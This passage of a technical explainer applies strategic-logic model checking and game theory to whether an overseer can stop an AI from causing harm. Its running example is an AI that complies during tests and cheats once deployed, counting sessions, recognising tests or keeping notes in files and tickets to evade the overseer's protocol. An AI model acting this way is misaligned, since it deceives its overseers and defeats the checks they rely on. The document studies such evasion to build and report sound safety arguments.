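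*VITAMIN* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) describes a framework that keeps logics, models and checking algorithms in separate modules, so that developers can add one without changing the others. It runs in a web browser and can take a beginner through the model question by question. The paper gives no running times. Ferrando and Malvone published the source code of the architecture but not of the modules, which is a drawback for a safety argument that outsiders should be able to inspect.

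In June 2026, *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* combined VITAMIN's checker for natural strategies with a language model, Qwen3-32B. The language model proposes a list of rules, and the checker accepts the list only if it achieves the goal. On a benchmark of 4,211 problems, the combination reached the right outcome 92% of the time. It handled structures of up to 50 states, coalitions of up to 11 agents and complexity limits of up to 100. Because the checker verifies every proposal, an accepted strategy is as reliable as one found by exhaustive search. If the language model fails to propose a working strategy, one may still exist. The method could therefore help a company find a safe procedure for its overseer, but it can't show that an AI has no harmful plan.

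Whether VITAMIN combines limited information, recall and strategy sharing depends on the module. None of the other programs combines all three. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* shows how to translate between logics that cover different parts of this combination, but leaves the use of existing tools to future work.

### Which way an approximation is safe

A proof that an AI cannot force harm also covers an AI with less information or memory, but not one with more. It is therefore safe for a tool to overestimate the AI's information or memory, but not to underestimate them.

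For the overseer, by contrast, the safe approximation is to assume less information or memory than the overseer really has, because a strategy that keeps the system safe with little of either is also available to an overseer who has more.

| Claim to prove | Safe way to simplify the overseer | Safe way to simplify the AI |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe | let it know or remember less | not needed; the AI is already unrestricted |
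| ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm | not needed; the overseer is already unrestricted | let it know or remember more |
| ∃y ∀x (overseer, y)(AI, x) G safe | let it know or remember less | let it know or remember more |

In the turn-based game with two logs, for example, a tool that models every player as having full information reports that the overseer can guarantee safety by always inspecting the right log. The real overseer can't do this because it can't see which log the AI tampered with.

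A modeller can use HyMASMC to prove that an AI cannot force harm, whatever the AI really sees. If HyMASMC shows that the overseer can guarantee an outcome, that result is reliable only if the real overseer sees the whole state. MCMAS-SLK has the opposite problem when it checks "harm is preventable", because it treats both sides as memoryless. That assumption is safe for the overseer but not for an AI that might remember something.

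A tool that cannot express strategy sharing, such as STV, can still prove that a group of copies cannot force harm, because having to share a strategy only limits the copies further.

#### Nested operators

A formula can contain both kinds of claim. For example, ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm requires that the overseer can keep the AI out of every state from which the AI could force harm. A single setting for all agents is then unsafe for either the claim about the overseer or the claim about the AI.

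Giving everyone full information in the model overstates what the overseer can do. In the turn-based game with two logs, this makes the formula true, although the real overseer cannot prevent a wrong inspection.

Restricting every agent to memoryless strategies understates what the AI can do. In the version with one compulsory test, suppose the AI is deterministic and sees only "a session", and the overseer's only move in the initial state is to start the test. The formula ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩X ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm means that the overseer can move to a state from which the AI cannot force harm. This is true if the AI forgets the test. If the AI remembers having had a session, it can comply in the first session and cheat in the second, so the formula is false.

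A proof has to understate a coalition's abilities wherever the coalition operator has an even number of negations in front of it, including none, and overstate them wherever the number is odd. Being on the left side of an implication also counts as a negation.

A modeller can follow this rule even with tools that have only one setting. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm for memoryless strategies, which starts with the innermost operators and works outwards. The modeller can do the same by hand:

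1. Check ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm in every state with a tool that overstates the AI.
2. Label the states where the answer is no. Some harmless states may lack the label, but no state from which the real AI could force harm will have it.
3. Check whether the overseer can stay in labelled states, using a tool that understates the overseer.

This also works if the same agent needs both treatments. The formula ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm means that the AI can keep itself from ever being able to force harm. Here the modeller has to overstate the AI's abilities in the inner part and understate them in the outer part.

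### What a check proves when it gives no answer

The table below applies the main approximation techniques to the question whether the AI can force harm.

| Technique | Result that settles the question | What any other result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give the AI perfect information | No harmful strategy exists, so the AI cannot force harm | The strategy found may require information the AI lacks |
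| Allow only memoryless strategies | A harmful strategy exists, so the AI can force harm | An AI with memory may have one |
| Raise the memory bound step by step | A harmful strategy exists at some bound | An AI with more memory than the last bound may have one |
| Merge states into an abstract model | Either answer, if the abstract model gives one | Everything, until the modeller splits some merged states |
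| Assume-guarantee reasoning | Each instance can do its part under assumptions that fit together | Other assumptions might have worked |

The same techniques apply to whether the overseer can guarantee safety, but in that case the company hopes the answer is yes. If a program runs out of time during an exhaustive search, it has ruled out only the strategies it tried.

Assuming **perfect information** gives an upper limit on what the AI can do, and allowing only **memoryless strategies** gives a lower limit. If both assumptions lead to the same answer, the question is settled. In the test-then-deploy example, the answers differ for an AI that sees only "a session" but remembers its sessions, because it can force harm with perfect information but not without memory.

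Jamroga and Kurpiewski start from the perfect-information strategy and try to repair it. Their algorithm looks for conflicts, which are pairs of indistinguishable states where the strategy prescribes different actions. It then changes actions to reduce the conflicts or narrow the set of outcomes. In the example, the initial strategy "comply in tests, cheat in live" has two conflicts, one between test 1 and live and one between test 2 and live. No repair can succeed for a memoryless AI, because neither of its two uniform plans forces harm. In models where each state is indistinguishable from only a few others, the algorithm found winning uniform strategies that DominoDFS and a second STV method had missed. If the algorithm ends with a flawed strategy, a better one may still exist.

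**Raising the memory bound** uses the family of strategies defined by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, in which the AI remembers its last k observations. The modeller checks k = 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. With one compulsory test, the harmful plan appears at k = 2. In the test-then-deploy example, no harmful plan appears at any k, since the AI cannot force harm even with perfect recall. Usually, a series of negative answers doesn't show whether the next bound would change the result. Here, a negative answer at k = 4 is final, because the AI has made at most four observations by its last decision.

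**Abstraction** merges states to make the model smaller. The checker lets the other side decide which of the merged states the run is in when proving that the AI *can* force harm, and lets the AI decide when proving that it *cannot*. If the two versions give different answers, the result is "undefined", and the modeller splits a merged state and tries again, which is called *refinement*.

Suppose the AI sees the state and the modeller merges test 1 and test 2 into one state, "test", so that the move from test 1 to test 2 becomes a loop. If the other side decides where the run goes, the AI may comply forever without reaching live. If the AI decides, it can reach live and do harm. Because the two cases give different answers, the result is undefined until the modeller splits "test" again. The checker then correctly reports that the AI can force harm. Malvone lists an abstraction-refinement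 framework that Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone published in 2023 among the ways to deal with checks that are undecidable in general.

**Assume-guarantee reasoning** avoids building the whole system. Mikulski and colleagues check each member of a coalition separately against an *assumption*, a small machine that stands for the behaviour of everything else. In their running example, trains share a tunnel and a controller sets the signal. Each train has three local states and the controller has one more state than there are trains, so with ten trains the system has up to 3¹⁰ × 11, or about 650,000, combined states. Checking one train separately needs only its three states and its assumption about the signal.

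Mikulski and colleagues prove that two such schemes are *sound*, meaning that the coalition has the ability if all the separate checks succeed. This holds for both memoryless strategies and perfect recall. With recall, the schemes replace an undecidable problem with several single-agent checks, each of which an algorithm can complete. The simpler scheme's checks may fail even when the coalition has the ability. The other scheme is also *complete*, meaning that suitable assumptions exist whenever the coalition has the ability, but somebody still has to find them. If nobody finds them, the company has not shown that its instances are harmless.

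### Solvers for an AI that forgets

None of the techniques so far measures how likely harm is. For an AI that forgets and may randomise, measuring that means maximising a polynomial in its action probabilities. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published an open-source benchmark of 61 such problems. Some are larger versions of the test-then-deploy example, with more tests, several scenarios or several rounds of deployment. Others are about finding people in a network under privacy rules, and the rest are randomly generated.

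They compared two kinds of solver. Gurobi, a commercial program, guarantees a global optimum (up to a tiny error) if it finishes. *First-order methods* repeatedly adjust the AI's probabilities in the direction that raises its payoff, and stop where no small change helps. One family of these, *regret matching*, keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current mix, then plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. The variant RM⁺ also resets negative totals to zero.

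Gurobi finished 17 of the 61 problems within the time limit, which was usually four hours. On the simulation problems, it solved a decision tree with 66,000 nodes but not one with 105,000. RM⁺ handled trees with millions of nodes, also using a single processor thread. The table shows the AI's payoffs.

| Nodes in the simulation problem | Gurobi | RM⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 10.38 in 4 minutes | 10.38 in 1 second |
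| 66,000 | 6.94 in 91 minutes | 6.94 in 4 seconds |
| 540,000 | unfinished, best so far 6.41 | 8.54 in 19 seconds |
| 4 million | unfinished, no strategy found | 14.01 in 7 minutes |

The first-order methods found the optimal payoff on all eight simulation problems that Gurobi finished, but they sometimes missed it on other problems. On a random problem with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi proved an optimum of 1.00 after almost two hours, while the typical result of the first-order methods ranged from 0.90 to 0.97. The optimum is unknown for the larger simulation problems, so the results on the smaller ones are encouraging but don't prove that the methods found the optimum on the larger ones.

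#### Why a local optimum is no upper bound

A first-order method stops at a *local* optimum. Like the equilibria described earlier, this optimum gives only a lower bound on what the AI can achieve.

The test-then-deploy example shows this on a small scale. If the modeller gives the AI a payoff of 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, a forgetful AI's payoff is the chance of harm. A method that starts with a cheating probability above about 0.954 climbs to always cheating and returns 20% instead of the true maximum, 22.1%.

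The gap can be as large as one likes. Tewolde and colleagues construct the payoff function

f(x) = (xᵏ − ε)²/ε,

where x is the probability of one action. From x = 0 the function falls until xᵏ = ε and then rises steeply towards x = 1. With ε = 0.1 and k = 50, f is 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1. A method that starts below x ≈ 0.955 moves towards 0, so about 95% of random starts end at the bad optimum. The team ran each first-order method from 12 random starts. Here, all 12 would miss the better strategy with a probability of about 58%. An AI has such a payoff function if a plan pays off only when it follows the plan almost without exception over many decisions, because occasional attempts then give no hint of the reward.

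A company that needs an upper bound can again err on the safe side by modelling the AI as remembering more than it does. The best strategy with perfect recall is much easier to compute, and a forgetful AI can do no better. In the test-then-deploy example, the forgetful AI's maximum must lie between the 20% found from the bad start and the 64% for an AI that counts its sessions. The company can establish this range without solving the hard problem. If 64% is too high, it needs a tighter upper bound or a global solver that finishes.

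## Testing how far the verdict depends on each assumption

A model checker's verdict holds only under the model's assumptions, so the work is finished only when every assumption about the AI either has evidence behind it or doesn't affect the verdict. To find out which assumptions affect it, the modeller relaxes one at a time, reruns the check and records whether the verdict changes. Modellers call this a *sensitivity analysis*.

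The earlier calculations for the test-then-deploy example already supply the results:

| What the AI can tell | Greatest chance of harm if it may randomise | Can the overseer prevent harm from a deterministic AI? |
|---|---|---|
| only that it is in a session | 0.22 | yes, with at least one test |
| also whether it has had a session before | 0.25 | yes, with both tests |
| also how many sessions it has had | 0.64 | no |
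| whether the session is a test | 1.00 | no |

Remembering that there was an earlier session adds only three percentage points, but the overseer now has to run both tests to stop a deterministic AI, instead of just one. A modeller who recorded only "yes" in the last column would miss this change.

An AI that counts its sessions can succeed whenever the overseer runs both tests, which happens 64% of the time. Only an AI that recognises real use can also succeed in all the remaining cases.

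These jumps depend on the overseer's procedure. If zero, one and two tests were equally likely, as in the earlier case, the first three rows would all be 0.33.

The modeller can avoid some reruns by starting with the most generous assumptions about the AI's memory and coordination. If the result is acceptable even then, the modeller doesn't need to check the weaker versions.

### Assumptions that fail together

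Relaxing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of relaxing several together. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) criticises this method in scientific modelling because it doesn't properly explore the possible inputs. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) says it also neglects interactions between inputs and, with even a moderate number of them, covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. With six yes-or-no assumptions, the original model and the six single changes cover seven of the 64 combinations.

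In the test-then-deploy example, changing two assumptions together can reverse the verdict even though changing either one alone does not, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters. Suppose a setting in a file and the status of a ticket might each survive from one session to the next, and each holds one bit that the AI can read and write. The AI is deterministic and otherwise sees only "a session". If only the file setting or only the ticket status survives, the AI has two memory states, and the overseer can prevent harm by running both tests. If both survive, the AI has four memory states, which is enough to wait until both tests are over before causing harm, and the overseer can no longer prevent it.

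In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) automate a search of this kind for ordinary safety properties. They start with a system that is safe in a modelled environment, add transitions to the environment, and compute every *maximal* set of additions under which the system stays safe. A set is maximal if any further addition would break the safety property or violate what the modeller knows about the environment. There can be several maximal sets, as with the file and the ticket.

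One of their case studies is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, some of them fatal. The safety property requires a component called the flattener to be in place whenever an X-ray beam fires. In their model, this holds if the nurse chooses a beam, presses "enter", waits for the "beam ready" message and then fires. It also holds if the nurse presses "enter" repeatedly. Standard verification under the expected workflow had found both the Therac-25 and the older Therac-20 safe. However, the Therac-20 tolerates strictly more deviations from that workflow, and comparing the two machines exposes the critical software bug in the Therac-25.

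The deviations add transitions between existing states, whereas giving an AI memory adds new states, so a modeller has to test combinations of memory and coordination limits separately. Not every combination needs a check, because relaxing a limit only adds to the AI's possible strategies. If harm can't be prevented under one combination, it can't be prevented under any combination that relaxes some of those limits and tightens none.

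Suppose the company makes four assumptions: the AI cannot see the test label, it doesn't randomise, the file doesn't survive and the ticket doesn't survive. Each assumption can hold or fail, which gives 16 combinations. A visible label or randomisation is enough to reverse the verdict, which settles the 12 combinations that include either or both. The modeller needs only six checks: the original model, the four single changes, and the file and ticket together.

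### The value of recall

A modeller can also measure how much a result depends on forgetting. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, define the *value of recall* as

(the player's payoff with perfect recall) / (the player's payoff in the original game).

With perfect recall, the player remembers everything it has seen and done but learns nothing else. Both payoffs must use the same *solution concept*, a rule for deciding which strategies count as solutions, such as choosing the best strategy or the worst equilibrium.

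In the test-then-deploy example, the AI's best payoff rises from 2.43 to 6.76 when it can count its sessions, so the value of recall, the ratio of the two payoffs, is about 2.8. An AI that sees the label can get 10, but the value of recall excludes this further rise because it comes from new information. Recall and new information can't always be separated this way. If the AI sees the label for a moment and then forgets it, perfect recall gives it the label too. Berker and colleagues show that a modeller can rewrite any game with hidden information in this form.

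For a lone player who chooses the best strategy, recall can raise the payoff only if the game involves absentmindedness or random draws. Otherwise, the value of recall is 1. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) shows that, without absentmindedness, a player who forgets only their own actions can achieve the same results with deterministic strategies as one with perfect recall. An AI that forgets only its own actions can work them out from its strategy, so this kind of forgetting does not protect the company.

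#### How large it can get

To see the effect of absentmindedness, suppose the overseer runs n compulsory tests and then deploys the AI, which gets 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. An AI that sees only "a session" and remembers nothing has to comply n times and then cheat, using the same probabilities each time. It does best by cheating with probability 1/(n + 1), and its chance of success is

α = (n/(n + 1))ⁿ × 1/(n + 1).

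Berker and colleagues call α the *absentmindedness coefficient* of an outcome. They prove that without random draws, the value of recall is at most 1/α, where α is the coefficient of the player's best outcome. In this example it is exactly 1/α, because an AI with perfect recall always succeeds. The value of recall is therefore 4 for one test, 6.75 for two and about 2,720 for 1,000. These figures come from applying their formula to this example and are not published results. Adding tests therefore makes a forgetful AI less dangerous, but the safety argument then depends more heavily on its forgetting.

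For games with random draws but no absentmindedness, the bound is a *branching factor* β, computed from how the draws branch. For games with both, the bound is the largest β divided by the smallest α. In the test-then-deploy example, β is 3, one for each possible number of tests, and the smallest α is 4/27. This gives a bound of about 20, far above the actual value of 2.8. The bound is loose because it depends only on the shape of the decision tree and what the AI can tell apart, and so must hold for any payoffs and probabilities.

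Computing the value of recall exactly is NP-hard, even with one player. Approximating it to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard if the solution concept is the worst equilibrium of the kinds Berker and colleagues study.

They also ask which limited improvement in memory would help a player most. In their version, the modeller may split the player's information sets a fixed number of times, and each split lets the player tell apart some situations it used to confuse. Finding the best splits is NP-hard, even with an oracle that instantly gives the best payoff in any one-player game. A company that wants to know which small memory leak would help its AI most faces the same problem, but it can still compare a short list of candidates, such as the entries in its variable inventory.

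#### When more memory lowers a payoff

Giving a lone decision-maker more memory cannot lower its best payoff, because it can ignore the extra memory and follow its old strategy. So if the modeller reruns the analysis with more memory and gets a lower maximum, the solver has probably stopped at a local optimum.

Equilibria don't have this guarantee. Berker and colleagues describe a one-player game in which the player chooses left or right twice. Without recall, the only equilibrium is to go left both times, for a payoff of 1. With recall, there is a second equilibrium with a payoff close to 0. The player goes right first, and would also go right after a first move to the left. Changing only the first move doesn't help, because the player would then make a bad second move. Changing only that second move has no effect, because the player never reaches it.

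A stricter definition of equilibrium, which makes the player consider decisions it could have reached, removes this problem when the player has perfect recall. With partial recall, a worse equilibrium can still appear, even under the new version of the stricter definition. A sensitivity table should therefore use the AI's best payoff, or an upper bound on it, rather than the payoff from whichever equilibrium a solver finds.

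With two players, recall can hurt both. In another of their examples, Alice decides whether to use an investment bot called Bobble, which starts with a free trial:

| What happens | Bobble's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks out | 0 | ε, a small amount |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 2ε |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial and with the money | 2 | 1 |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then takes the money | 3 | 0 |

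Suppose Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over and cooperates with probability p each time. If Alice uses it, its expected payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p², which is greatest at p = 1, so Bobble always cooperates and Alice uses it. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice expects this and walks out, so Bobble's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and Alice's from 1 to ε.

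Bobble's memory lowers its payoff only because Alice knows about it and can refuse. An AI's memory could similarly reduce harm if the company responded by not deploying the AI, but not if the company kept its old procedure. The modeller should therefore say whether the overseer's procedure stayed the same between reruns. If the modeller changes a forgetful player's memory, they also need to recompute the equilibrium. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* gives a game whose only Nash equilibrium stops being an equilibrium when the players gain perfect recall.

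### What a proof covers and what a test covers

A formal check covers every strategy in a simplified model, while an empirical evaluation covers only the strategies an AI used in the real system or something close to it. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) name the weakness of each in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. An *evaluation gap* exists if a system passes its tests but would violate its requirements in some situation the model includes. A sound proof closes this gap for a fixed model and fixed requirements. A *model gap* is a difference between the model and the real world, which no proof within the model can rule out.

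Evaluations miss plans that the AI has no chance to carry out during testing. Suppose a company runs a test series 10,000 times, with at most two sessions per series, and the AI's plan is to comply twice and then cheat. No series reaches a third session, so the company never sees the AI cheat, however many times it repeats the series. A formal check that allows the AI to count its sessions includes this plan and shows that it can lead to harm, even if no AI has ever tried it.

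Formal checks miss failures that their assumptions exclude. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose core software had machine-checked proofs. One system's proof assumed a reliable network, but the system sent data by a method that can deliver the same packet twice, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one.

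All 16 bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools or the thin layer of code that connects the verified software to the rest of the computer. The team spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for errors in the verified protocols, but found none. They found many such errors in reports on comparable unverified systems. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests that the proofs worked for what they covered and that the remaining risk was in their assumptions.

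A company can therefore run empirical tests on its model's assumptions as well as on the AI's behaviour. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the unverified parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. For an AI, similar tests could check whether notes survive a reset or whether a tool displays a session number. Evaluations also depend on assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues list cases from 2026 in which the evaluators wrongly assumed that the test environment was isolated.

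### What to report

Krentsel and colleagues recommend a versioned argument that links the main safety claim to its evidence, its assumptions, its approved scope, the people responsible and the conditions that would invalidate it. A report on a check in strategic logic should contain at least the entries below. The examples describe an imaginary company.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The overseer can prevent harm by running both tests: ∃y ∀x (overseer, y)(AI, x) G safe |
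| Semantics | Uniform memoryless strategies for both; the AI sees "a session" in test 1, test 2 and live |
| Randomisation | Not allowed; the software always picks the most probable token |
| Variables left out | Files, because the company restores a clean copy before each session; tickets, because no session can read them |
| Evidence for each assumption, with its date | *Files:* staff left a marker file and confirmed that the next session could not find it, 1 October 2026. *Randomisation:* 500 repeats of one input gave the same output, 2 October 2026. *Observation:* the model could not tell matched test and real sessions apart when asked, 2 October 2026 |
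| Changes that reverse the verdict | Randomisation; a visible test label; surviving information with three or more possible values |
| Events that void the result | A new model version; a change to the sampling settings; a new memory feature; a new tool that shows earlier activity |

In this example, the observation entry has the weakest evidence, because an untrusted model might not answer honestly. The entry may also go out of date quickly, since the newest models in Li and colleagues' study were the best at recognising tests.

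Krentsel and colleagues also recommend monitoring important assumptions while the system is in use. Before every session, the imaginary company could have a program compare the model version, sampling settings and list of tools with those in the report. If any has changed, the result is void until someone reruns the check, even if the AI has done nothing wrong.
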